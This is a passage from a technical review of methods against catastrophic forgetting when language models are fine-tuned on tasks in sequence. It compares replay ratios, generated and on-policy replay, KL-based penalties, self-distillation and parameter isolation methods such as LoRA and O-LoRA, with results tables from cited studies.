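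Small differences between neighbouring rows don't mean much. The stage-by-stage scores in Chen and colleagues' appendix give a backward transfer of −11.3 without replay and −3.7 with 1% replay, compared with −13.93 and −4.27 in the main results. The main results average three random seeds, so the appendix may show a single run.

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement in backward transfer from the first 1% of replay came from FOMC, the monetary-policy task. Without replay, its score fell from 73.7% to zero after training on ScienceQA, recovered to 65.8% one task later, and ended at 28.4%. With 1% replay, it never fell below 65.5% and ended at 69.9%.

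Replay made almost no difference to the meeting summaries, which lost 9.1 points without it and 9.3 points with it. This fits the earlier explanation that a few examples mainly restore the old task's answer format, since good summaries seem to depend on more than format. A developer also can't judge a replay setting from the average across tasks alone, because one task that collapses and recovers can dominate it.

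### Storing more or rehearsing more

Hazard and colleagues varied buffer size and replay ratio separately on the 15-task sequence, using T5. For the results below, they chose examples at random and added them to the buffer at the end of each task.

| Examples stored (ratio 1:4) | Accuracy | Replay ratio (300 stored) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71.5 | 1:2 | 73.4 |
| 300 | 72.3 | 1:4 | 72.3 |
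| 500 | 72.4 | 1:8 | 69.1 |
| 1,500 | 73.0 | 1:16 | 66.6 |

Storing ten times as many examples raised the score by 1.5 points, while replaying stored examples an eighth as often lowered it by 6.7 points. Per doubling, the replay ratio changed the score about five times as much as the buffer size did.

Much of this follows from the number of examples in a training stage. Each task supplies 1,000 new examples, so a ratio of 1:4 means about 250 replayed examples per stage. A buffer of 1,500 holds six times that many. At 1:16 the model sees only about 62 old examples per stage, or four or five from each old task by the end of the sequence. If the batches stay at 64 new and 32 old examples, only two of about sixteen steps include replay, so the model trains for long stretches with no old examples to counter forgetting.

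For tasks like these, keeping only ten examples per task reduces performance little, as long as the model trains on them often. This may not hold for tasks that depend on many separate facts, where the number of distinct examples should matter more. The 15-task sequence can't be used to test this because it consists mostly of classification.

How much buffer size matters depends somewhat on the selection rule. When the buffer keeps the most surprising examples, growing it from 150 to 1,500 adds 3.2 points. With a plain reservoir, buffer size hardly matters, and accuracy stays within a point at ratios from 1:2 to 1:8, then drops by four points at 1:16.

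### Overfitting to a small buffer

Rehearsing often from a tiny buffer could make the model memorise the stored examples, but Hazard and colleagues did not test this very far in either of their sweeps. With 150 examples at 1:4, or 300 at 1:2, the model sees each stored example about 1.7 times per stage. Neither sweep combined the smallest buffer with the heaviest replay.

TRACE is a harder test, because Chen and colleagues trained for three to seven passes per task. If the buffer kept the same 50 examples of the first task throughout, the model went through them 35 times. Its test score on that task, Chinese stance detection, fell from 55.8% to 50.9% over the next two tasks and then rose to 53.5% by the end. If the model had been memorising those examples, the score should have declined steadily. The meeting summaries didn't decline steadily either. Their score dropped about eleven points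 during the next task and then stayed around 60.

This is indirect evidence. A direct test would compare the model's loss on stored examples with its loss on unseen examples of the same task, and neither paper reports this comparison. The paper also doesn't specify whether the ordinary replay runs drew a new 1% at each stage, which would make memorisation less likely.

### What raises the need for replay

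Continual pre-training gives the clearest evidence that a larger change in the data calls for more replay. In this setting, the model keeps learning to predict raw text, often hundreds of billions of tokens. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, started with models trained on the Pile, a mostly English collection. They used 5% replay when the new data were another English collection with similar sources, and 25% when they were German web text. With a suitable learning rate, these amounts brought average performance close to that of a model trained from scratch on all the data.

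Ibrahim and colleagues also cite two other projects that used 30% and 60% replay, and recommend trying several percentages on a small number of tokens first, because the differences appear very early in training.

These percentages are shares of each batch, so they can't be compared directly with the 1% rule. A 25% share is one old token for every three new ones. T0's "1%" came to more than one old example for every two new ones, which is heavier replay by this measure.

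Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the amount of replay follow from the state of the model. At each step they take a pool of candidates twice the size of the batch, about half new text and half old, and score each one:

score of new text = current loss − loss of a model specialised in the new data

score of old text = current loss − loss of the original model

The new-text score estimates how much the model still has to learn, and the old-text score measures how much it has forgotten. The highest-scoring half of the pool becomes the training batch. At the start, the current model is the original model, so all old text scores zero and the batches are almost entirely new text. As the model learns the new text and starts to forget the old, more old text is selected. In tests on legal and German text with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the share of old text rose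 to 19–32% by the end of training.

In one comparison on legal text, the method reduced forgetting by 43% relative to a fixed 10% replay share, and the model learned the new domain equally well. Part of the advantage comes from replaying different material. In the German test with the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the method replayed the kinds of text that the model forgot most without replay at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data. Fixed replay trains just as much on text that the model would have remembered anyway.

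The 19–32% optimum assumes that a unit of old loss matters exactly as much as a unit of new loss, so a developer who cares more about old abilities would want more replay. The timing also conflicts with MSSR and FOREVER, which replay most at the start of a task. Damage came early in the biographies experiment, so waiting for forgetting to appear may work better in long pre-training runs than in short fine-tuning ones.

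The learning rate also matters because it sets how far each step moves the weights. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate improved learning of the new data but increased forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in small models, where lower rates reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps. Replay let them use a high rate and finish much sooner without heavy forgetting. A replay percentage that works at one learning rate may therefore be too small at a higher one.

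Longer task sequences also seem to need more replay. In Hazard and colleagues' main results, T5 with reservoir replay finished 3.1 points below multi-task training on the four-task benchmark and 7.2 points below it on the 15-task sequence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps were about 10 and 19 points. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and the four-task benchmark has 5,000 training examples per task, while the 15-task sequence has 1,000.

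Still, the gap should grow as tasks accumulate, because a fixed replay ratio leaves fewer examples for each old task. At a ratio of 1:2, a stage with 1,000 new examples replays 500 old ones. All 500 can come from the first task while the model learns the second, but when it learns the fifteenth, each old task gets about 36. Keeping the number of replayed examples per task constant avoids this dilution, but then each new task makes every later stage longer.

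The evidence on low numerical precision is much weaker. Developers often save memory through quantization, storing weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on LLaMA-3.1-8B at all three precisions. The model learned a group of language-understanding tasks, then school mathematics, then programming, with replay from 0% to 20% of each old dataset. At every precision, 0.1% replay raised accuracy on the language tasks, measured after the mathematics stage, from about 45% to 65%.

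Without replay, the 16-bit model forgot the most, even though its weights were the most precise. At 20% replay, the 4-bit model averaged 79.0% on the language tasks and the 16-bit model 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rounding noise in coarser weights discourages overfitting to the new task, though they did not test this.

The paper's advice on quantized models is also inconsistent. The abstract says that they need less replay for the same retention, but the recommendations call for 10–20% replay for 8-bit and 4-bit models on mathematics, compared with a general minimum of 5–10%. Each setting had only one run and the paper reports no confidence intervals, so it doesn't establish whether quantization raises or lowers the amount of replay needed.

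### What replay costs the new task

Low levels of replay do almost no harm to learning the new task. Scialom and colleagues found no visible difference in new-task learning among 0%, 0.25% and 1% replay. On six of the seven later TRACE tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1% replay scored within a point of the model without replay when tested just after learning each task. On the other, an arithmetic task, it scored 8.6 points higher.

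The drawback of replay is easier to see when old examples replace new ones. In SuRe, replay enlarges the batch, so the model still sees all the new data, but training takes more computation. Ibrahim and colleagues keep the computation fixed, so 5% replay means 5% less new text.

Thede and colleagues also compare runs with equal numbers of training tokens, and their German results for Qwen3.5-9B show diminishing returns. Lower is better in both columns:

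| Fixed replay share | Loss on new German text | Rise in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.793 | 0.419 |
| 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 |
| 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 |

Replay at 17% removes 92% of the forgetting and barely affects how well the model learns German. Increasing replay to 32% removes another four percentage points of the forgetting but reduces new learning several times as much as 17% does. That reduction is still small, and in a 35-billion-parameter model, 32% replay lowered the loss on the new text from 1.777 to 1.753.

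The general-text figures probably overstate the benefit of replay. Qwen's original training data are not public, so the replayed text came from another model's data, and Qwen could have improved its score partly by learning that text. On multiple-choice tests of general abilities, 32% replay removed only 64% of the loss.

### When more replay cannot help

Replay helps a model retain what it learned earlier, but the model also needs enough capacity to store it. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes. Once training has filled that capacity, the model can't store new information without losing some of the old.

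They tested this by training small models on English and then fine-tuning them on Spanish, with the objective

L = L_new + λ·L_replay

Here L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that change. Although this differs from ordinary replay of task examples, raising λ has a similar purpose to raising the replay ratio.

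A model that had already trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice for getting the most out of a fixed amount of compute, learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens for 6 million parameters. It got worse at English whenever it got better at Spanish, and changing λ only changed how much English it lost and how much Spanish it gained.

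In a wider set of runs, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it reached a target loss on Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. All the models reached the target with a weak penalty, but they suffered severe forgetting. The small or heavily trained models failed to reach it when the penalty was strong. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started from the same loss on the original data, as expected if forgetting results from limited model capacity.

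These experiments may matter for small models in practical use, because developers now train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to lower inference costs. But tokens per parameter is only a rough guide to how much of a model's capacity is in use. Most of Marek and colleagues' models had no more than 46 million parameters, and each learned a single new task.

Their one experiment on a model of more ordinary size, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed no such limit. The model learned to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and the penalty almost eliminated its forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge. Even among the small models, adding replay usually reduced forgetting far more than choosing a larger model did.

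A developer can look for the point where more replay stops helping by raising the replay ratio and tracking scores on both the old tasks and the new one. If the old tasks improve only as the new one gets worse, and longer training doesn't help, the model may lack the capacity to learn them all. A larger model or additional weights would then be a better remedy than more replay.

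## Replay when the old data are unavailable

Ordinary replay needs the old examples, which may be unavailable because a customer demanded the deletion of its records, a licence expired, or the developer started from a released model whose training data are secret. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), gives privacy and access restrictions as the reasons for replaying generated examples instead of real ones.

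Even a complete set of task buffers contains no examples of the abilities a chat model had before the first task, such as doing arithmetic and answering general questions.

### What a task buffer leaves unprotected

In the abstract of the TRACE paper, Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA-2-13B-Chat fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, after training on the eight tasks. Their results table has the same end point but starts at 43.1%:

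| Test | Original model | After eight tasks | With replay | With a LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 49.7 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 54.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Questions in many languages (TyDiQA) | 27.7 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 26.9 |

The replay run used 10% of the earlier tasks' data, plus some general instruction examples. It completely prevented forgetting on the eight tasks, with a backward transfer of +0.4. It also recovered more than half of the lost reasoning score, but less than one point in mathematics. Replay helped T0's general abilities more, probably because T0's buffer came from the 50 datasets that had taught it to follow instructions.

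Some of the loss in mathematics may come from the model learning to answer without written working. GSM8K problems need several steps of working, whereas the two arithmetic tasks in TRACE have bare numbers as answers. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on answers with written reasoning, its GSM8K score ended 12.7 points higher than after ordinary sequential training. But that run also used 500 examples per task instead of 5,000, so there was less training to cause damage.

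### Replaying general text

The simplest substitute for missing data is public text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GeRe*, replayed the same 1,000 texts throughout the 15-task sequence, with no examples of earlier tasks:

1. Pick 1,000 texts at random from SlimPajama, an open collection modelled on the pre-training data of the first LLaMA.
2. Run the original model over them once and save the activations (internal values) of its last layer.
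3. Add the same 1,000 texts to the training data for every task.
4. Train on everything with the ordinary loss, and add a penalty when the activations on the general texts move away from the saved ones.

The penalty applies only when an activation leaves its original band. To set the bands, Zhang and colleagues compute the mean m and standard deviation σ of each of the layer's dimensions over all the texts, then divide the dimension's range into three bands at m − σ and m + σ. If m is 0, σ is 1 and the saved value is 1.4, the original band starts at 1, so a new value of 1.1 incurs no penalty and a new value of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.3.

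These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B when they trained all the weights:

| Training | MMLU | Average over 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5 | |
| No replay | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| General text, ordinary loss | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| Also matching the original output probabilities | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| Also matching the saved activations exactly | 60.7 | 72.6 |
| Also keeping activations in their bands | 60.8 | 74.5 |
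| Multi-task training | | 81.0 |

Replaying general text alone recovered 12 of the 28 points lost on MMLU but barely improved performance on the old tasks. Adding the activation penalty nearly doubled the task average. The bands make little difference, since exact matching scores within two points of them.

The saved activations come from a model that had never trained on the 15 tasks, so they can't contain information about those tasks. The penalty probably works by limiting how far each new task moves the network. Zhang and colleagues saw scores on two old tasks, MNLI and CB, drop after training on COPA and recover during later tasks. COPA's instructions list no answer options. The drop looks like spurious forgetting, which limiting changes across the whole network could plausibly reduce. Most of the tasks in the sequence are classification, so the result may not hold for tasks that depend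 on many separate facts.

The results were different with LoRA adapters on only 0.042% of the weights. The model scored 73.4 on the tasks without any replay, and replaying general text raised this to 75.5. The penalty then mainly helped general knowledge, raising MMLU from 58.7 to 65.3, close to the original score.

### Replaying examples that the model writes

A language model can also write its own replay examples. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, introduced this approach for sequences of language tasks, using the smallest version of GPT-2:

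1. While the model learns a task, train it on each example in two ways: to answer the question, and to write the whole example, question included, after a special start marker.
2. Before the next task, give the model the marker and sample new examples. Their number is a fraction γ of the new task's size.
3. Discard malformed examples, which are about 0.5–1% of the total.
4. Train on the generated examples together with the new task's data.

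When all tasks share a single marker, examples of the oldest tasks soon become very rare. If γ is 1%, the first task makes up about 1% of the training data for the second task. The model then learns to generate examples in those proportions, so the first task's share drops to about 0.01% for the third. Sun and colleagues fixed this by giving each task its own marker and an equal share of the generated examples.

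On five very different tasks, from question answering to writing database queries, the average score was 51.5 without replay and 76.6 with multi-task training. Generated examples with separate markers gave 71.5 at γ = 5% and 74.3 at γ = 20%. Real examples gave 74.5 and 76.0, so it took about four times as many generated examples to match the real ones. One reason may be that some generated examples don't belong to the task whose marker prompted them, as *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) points out.

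LAMOL also works only if the developer trained the model to write examples of a task before the task's data were lost, which rules out most released models.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, avoid this by using a few examples in the prompt:

1. Show the base model two examples of the old task and let it write a new one, with both an input and an answer. Repeat with different pairs.
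2. Discard the answers and have the latest fine-tuned model answer the generated inputs.
3. Sort the results into 20 clusters, keep examples near the centre of each, and replay them in later stages.

The base model generates the inputs because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The answers come from the fine-tuned model because it has learned the task.

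On five tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, averaged over three orders, Llama-2-7B scored as follows:

| Replay | Average Rouge-L | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | −42.4 |
| 1% real examples | 49.7 | −4.0 |
| 10% real examples | 50.3 | −3.0 |
| Self-synthesized examples | 52.2 | −0.8 |
| Multi-task training | 53.1 | |

With ten tasks, replay with generated examples again scored higher than replay with 10% real examples (63.2 against 61.5). These results contradict *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022), which treats replay with a few real examples as a strict upper bound on what generated examples can achieve.

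The method still used real data, because Huang and colleagues took their prompt examples from 1% of each old training set, or 20 examples per task. They suggest that people could write the examples by hand, which would let the method work without the old data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies a similar idea to general abilities by using the base model to reconstruct a general instruction dataset and mixing it with the new data.

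### Sampling from a start token alone

Marek and colleagues remove the prompt examples too. Before training on the new task, they freeze a copy of the model and use it to generate replay text, giving it only the token that marks the beginning of a text. With suitable start tokens, a tiny model that learned four number tasks in sequence, such as addition and sorting, could still do all four.

It is less obvious that this will work for a chat model, which may not be able to write realistic user requests because instruction tuning usually trains it only on the answers. But when given the start token and no chat formatting, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote text like its pre-training data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

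Training on such text has a precise meaning. Let π be the frozen original model and θ the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far θ's predictions have moved from π's:

KL(π ‖ θ) = E[log π(x) − log θ(x)], where x is text sampled from π

The first term doesn't depend on θ, so training can't change it. The second term, −log θ(x), is the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text. Minimising that loss is therefore the same, on average, as minimising the KL divergence from the original model. The divergence is zero when θ equals π and grows as the new task moves the weights, so this replay pulls the model back toward the original, as replaying real examples does.

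The argument fails for text from another source. If the text comes from a distribution q, the average loss is

E[−log θ(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ θ), where x is text sampled from q

H(q), the entropy of the text, is fixed, so the loss is now lowest when the model's predictions match q. Training therefore moves the model towards the substitute text and away from its original behaviour.

A developer can avoid this by applying the KL penalty directly. At each position in the replayed text, the penalty compares all of the original model's next-token probabilities with the new model's. It is zero when the two models agree, regardless of who wrote the text. Computing it requires an extra pass through the frozen original model.

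The Verilog experiment fits this analysis. Since Llama's pre-training data aren't public, Marek and colleagues replayed text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. With the ordinary loss, this made Llama forget more than no replay did. With the KL penalty, the same text almost eliminated forgetting, and text generated by Llama worked equally well.

The KL penalty also worked better than the ordinary loss on self-generated text, even though the two are equal on average. Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. A sampled text contains only one of them, and the ordinary loss counts only that word as correct. The KL penalty uses both probabilities every time, so its gradient is less noisy.

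GeRe's results fit less well. Training on general text with the ordinary loss reduced forgetting, and matching the original model's output probabilities added only half a point on MMLU. SlimPajama may be closer to Llama's own data than the OLMo text is, but that wouldn't explain why matching probabilities helped so little. Zhang and colleagues tried only one strength for the probability-matching penalty but several for the penalties on activations, so their comparison may understate its benefit.

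### Does LoRA protect general abilities?

Without replay, a model can forget earlier training even when a LoRA adapter leaves its original weights frozen. Marek and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics. LoRA learned less of the mathematics, and its predictions on the original text worsened more.

Other experiments gave different results. In TRACE, the 13-billion-parameter model still scored 24.7% on GSM8K after training with LoRA but only 2.1% after full fine-tuning, although it forgot far more of the eight tasks with LoRA. In the GeRe experiments, LoRA without replay did better than full fine-tuning on both MMLU and the tasks.

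The learning rate may account for some of the disagreement. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method, whereas Wang and colleagues gave LoRA ten times the rate of full fine-tuning and Zhang and colleagues about 33 times. The studies also used different measures, and loss on general text can rise without much effect on multiple-choice scores. They do establish that freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that general abilities survive.

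### Keeping the questions and replacing the answers

On-Policy Replay suits a developer who still has the old prompts. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model itself. After each task, Chen and colleagues build the buffer as follows:

1. Have the current model answer every prompt from every earlier task once, with little randomness.
2. Score the answers.
3. Keep the highest-scoring ones, with an equal number for each old task.
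4. Add them to the next task's data and train with the ordinary loss.

One version scores answers with each task's own test metric, such as exact match or word overlap. The other uses the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer.

The KL argument applies here, except that the selection step makes training pull the model towards the better part of its earlier behaviour rather than all of it. The model also gives many of these answers a high probability already, so training on them produces small gradients and changes the weights only slightly.

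With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TRACE, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay, 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| On-Policy Replay, 1%, scored by test metric | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| On-Policy Replay, 1%, scored by confidence | 65.11 | −2.08 |
| Ordinary replay, 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
| On-Policy Replay, 10%, scored by test metric | 65.92 | −0.65 |
| On-Policy Replay, 10%, lowest-scoring answers | 65.01 | −3.47 |

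At 1%, On-Policy Replay removed almost half of the forgetting that ordinary replay left. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the individual task scores in the same paper average 65.5 for ordinary replay and 66.1 for On-Policy Replay, a gap of 0.6 points instead of 2.9. The gap also shrinks on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from 3.6 points to 0.9, but stays at about two points on Qwen3-8B.

At 10%, On-Policy Replay still led to less forgetting, but its final accuracy was slightly lower. Together, the two measures imply that the model scored about 0.8 points lower on the tasks when it first learned them. A developer with plenty of real examples may gain little from replacing the answers.

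Replaying the same model's lowest-scoring answers to the same prompts led to more than five times as much forgetting as replaying its best answers, and more than ordinary replay. Both sets of answers were the model's own outputs, so the test mainly shows that answer quality matters. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the benefit comes from using the model's own outputs. A run with unselected answers would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

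The method also needs more old data than the "1%" figure suggests. By the eighth task, the model answers up to 35,000 old prompts to fill a buffer of 50 examples. Scoring by the test metric also requires the original answers, so only the confidence-based version works once those answers have been deleted.

### Self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning, which doesn't need a buffer. According to Chen and colleagues, a copy of the model acts as a teacher, and a KL penalty at every training step discourages the model from departing from the teacher's predictions.

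In Chen and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, self-distillation led to less forgetting than any of the replay methods at 1%, with a backward transfer of −1.00, but its average accuracy was only 61.2. Nearly all of the shortfall relative to ordinary replay came from the meeting summaries, where self-distillation ended at 27.8 and ordinary replay at 59.7. On the other seven tasks, the two methods averaged within half a point of each other.

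The model scored only 26.6 on meeting summarisation right after training on it, so forgetting does not explain the poor result. Its training loss on that task levelled off early and stayed high. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty holds the model too close to its old behaviour on tasks that require a large change, and that the model picks up the teacher's invented details. They used the same training settings for every method, so other settings might do better.

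### Confident errors and leaked data

Generated replay preserves a model's mistakes along with its skills. The frozen copy in Marek and colleagues' method can only keep the model as it was just before the new task, so it can't restore anything that earlier training had already damaged. Self-synthesized rehearsal likewise uses the latest model's answers without checking them against correct ones.

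Scoring by confidence has the same weakness, because a fluent wrong answer can score as well as a right one. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason the confidence version ended at 59.6 on one arithmetic task, while the test-metric version ended at 67.7. Their stage-by-stage scores suggest another cause, because the confidence version was already at 57.1 when the model had just learned the task, before any of its answers to that task had entered the buffer. Fluent wrong answers could still do harm in principle, but this result is poor evidence that they do.

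Generated text can also defeat the purpose of deleting the old data, because language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. Generated examples that closely resemble the old data should work better as replay, but they are also more likely to repeat a real record. LAMOL adds to this risk by training the model to write the inputs, which ordinary instruction tuning doesn't do. Marek and colleagues did not test how much of their generated text repeats the training data.

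On-Policy Replay has to store the real inputs because it doesn't generate them. In a task such as sorting support tickets, those inputs contain the personal details, while the answers are only labels. Replaying public text, as in GeRe, carries the least risk of exposing private task data. A developer using generated examples can search them for long passages copied from the old data, but has to do so before deleting that data.

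## How parameter isolation works

Parameter isolation protects the weights that store what the model learned from earlier tasks, so it doesn't need old examples or substitutes for them. A network's output for a given input depends only on the weights that act on that input. If later training doesn't change any of those weights, the model gives the same answers to an old task as before, so its score on that task can't fall.

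Parameter isolation is guaranteed to prevent forgetting only when every weight that acts on an old input stays fixed and training adds no new weights that act on that input. Many methods protect only the weights that seem to matter most to an old task. Others freeze the old weights but add new ones that act on every input. These methods can reduce forgetting, but they aren't guaranteed to prevent it.

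### Why LoRA alone isolates nothing

A LoRA adapter acts on every input, and reusing one adapter for every task overwrites what it learned from earlier tasks, so freezing the pretrained weights W is not enough to isolate tasks.

In *HFT*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with reusing one LoRA adapter across the eight TRACE tasks. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had a backward transfer of −10.2 with full fine-tuning and −45.2 with the adapter. The 13-billion-parameter model had −9.4 and −30.0. Hui and colleagues suspect that the adapter is too small to hold eight tasks, so new learning displaces the old.

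LoRA doesn't reliably protect general abilities either. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on synthetic texts based on Brazil's official clinical guidelines. They then tested it on questions about the guidelines and on five other benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 68.8%:

| Training | Change on other benchmarks, smaller dataset | Change on other benchmarks, larger dataset | Guideline questions, larger dataset |
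|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −1.9 | −4.7 | 86.3 |
| LoRA | −6.0 | −7.7 | 77.1 |

LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The gap was widest on an instruction-following test, where LoRA lost 11.1 points with the smaller dataset and full fine-tuning lost 3.9. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the reason may be one found in earlier work, where LoRA added strong new directions to the weights, nearly at right angles to the existing ones, and these interfered with unrelated tasks. They did not test this explanation. Their experiment had only one stage of training, so it shows damage to general abilities rather than forgetting across a sequence of tasks.

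### A separate module for each task

Hard isolation meets the strict condition by giving each task its own module and using only the modules that existed when the model learned that task. Progressive Prompts does this with a trained string of input tokens, or prompt, for each task, and keeps the language model itself frozen:

1. For task 1, train prompt P₁.
2. For task 2, freeze P₁ and train P₂ while the model reads both prompts.
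3. For task 3, freeze P₁ and P₂ and train P₃ while the model reads all three.
4. To answer a question from task 2 later, give the model P₁ and P₂ but not P₃.

In the last step, the model has the same weights and prompts as at the end of training on task 2, so it gives the same answers and backward transfer is zero. Earlier tasks can still help later ones, because P₃ is trained with P₁ and P₂ in the input. But the input grows with each task. If each prompt has 10 tokens, inputs for the fifteenth task are 150 tokens longer.

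A developer can do the same with LoRA by training one adapter per task. For an input from task i, the layer computes

h = Wx + A_i B_i x

and ignores every other adapter. Forgetting is again zero, and the input doesn't get longer. But if each adapter starts from scratch, no task can help another.

Both designs need a way to choose the right module, which is a separate problem. They also have no module for a task the model hasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues, who introduced O-LoRA, argue that such methods in effect train a separate model for each task and so generalise poorly to new tasks.

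Zeng, Li and Ayesh (2025), in *Neural Networks Remember More*, tried to recover some transfer by starting each new adapter from the weights of the previous one. After the last task, they added up the changes from all the adapters, scaled by 0.25, which removed the need to select an adapter. On the five classification datasets with RoBERTa-large, an older language model, LoRA adapters averaged 22.0 with fresh starts and 75.5 when each started from the previous adapter.

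Adapters with unrelated random starting points probably don't combine into anything useful, which would explain the 53-point gain better than knowledge transfer, the explanation Zeng and colleagues give. A fresh adapter normally learns its own task well, so transfer can hardly account for a gain that large. When each adapter continues from the last, the final model is a weighted mix of versions of a single adapter, saved as it trained on the five tasks in turn. This is closer to the slow adapter in SuRe than to isolation.

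### Updating only some of the existing weights

Other methods limit which of the model's own weights can change, without adding modules. In half fine-tuning, Hui and colleagues freeze a random half of each layer for one task, then pick a different random half for the next. For example, training updates two of the four matrices in each attention layer. The embedding and output layers, which convert between tokens and the model's internal values, stay trainable throughout.

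The idea came from an experiment in which Hui and colleagues reset half of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's weights to their values before chat training. The reset restored much of the factual knowledge that the model had lost and only slightly reduced its other abilities.

On TRACE, half fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model's backward transfer from −10.2 to −5.6 and raised its average score from 45.7 to 51.3. For the 13-billion-parameter model, backward transfer improved by only 0.9 points.

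Half fine-tuning protects each task's weights only briefly. A matrix has a 1 in 2 chance of being frozen in each round, so the chance that it stays frozen through all seven tasks after the first is 1 in 128. The method probably reduces forgetting by keeping the weights closer to their original values. Hui and colleagues found that weights moved further from those values the more often they were selected for training, and that only those selected in all eight rounds moved about as far as in full fine-tuning.

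Adaptation-aware probing chooses the weights instead of picking them at random. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced it under the name TRACE, though it has no connection with the benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the original model for each task and train it on that task for one pass through the data.
2. Score each part of the model by how much the task seems to depend on it.
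3. Select the top 5% as the task's "core" weights.
4. Return to the original model and train it on the tasks in order, updating only the current task's core weights.

One scoring rule combines how far a part moved during the trial run with its Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the task's loss is to it:

score = 0.5 × (size of change) + 0.5 × (Fisher information)

with both quantities put on a common scale. The other rule looks for changes that are unusual for the task:

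score = 1 − average cosine similarity with the same part's changes on the other tasks

Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The "parts" are apparently whole matrices or vectors, since the cosine similarity of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1.

The cosine rule needs data from every task before the sequence starts, which a developer doesn't have if future tasks are unknown. The rule based on size and sensitivity could score each task as it arrives, although the published procedure scores them all at the start. Neither rule strictly isolates tasks. If a part belongs to the core of two tasks, the later task can change it again. Even with no overlap, an old task's input passes through the parts that later tasks have changed.

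Han and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on mathematics, then medical questions, then programming. Its average score was 27.5 with full fine-tuning, 46.3 with one reused LoRA adapter, 58.1 with the size-and-sensitivity rule and 63.3 with the cosine rule. But full fine-tuning on all three tasks at once, which leaves no earlier task to forget, scored only 36.3. So the full fine-tuning runs seem to have damaged the model for some reason other than training on the tasks in sequence, and updating only 5% of the weights may have helped mainly by limiting that damage.

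Performance was best when 5% of the weights were updated, and at 40% or more it fell below that of the best comparison method. Half fine-tuning improves results even though it chooses weights at random, so testing a random 5% would help show how much the scoring rules add.

### How O-LoRA keeps tasks apart

O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones, but it leaves all of them switched on. After t tasks, the layer computes

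h = Wx + A₁B₁x + A₂B₂x + … + A_tB_tx

for every input, so the model doesn't need to know which task it is doing. The adapters now share a single output, and O-LoRA tries to stop them from interfering by keeping their output directions at right angles.

Each adapter can add only certain directions to the layer's output. If a₁ … a_r are the columns of A and b₁ … b_r are the rows of B, then

ABx = a₁(b₁·x) + a₂(b₂·x) + … + a_r(b_r·x)

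The input and B determine the amounts, but the result is always a combination of A's columns. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the columns of A as the task's subspace. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every column of one is at right angles to every column of the other, which means

A_iᵀA_t = 0

This r × r matrix holds all the dot products between the old columns and the new ones. At rank 8 it has 64 entries. O-LoRA squares the entries, adds them up over all earlier tasks and includes the total in the loss:

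L = −Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ_(i<t) Σ_(j,k) (A_iᵀA_t)[j,k]²

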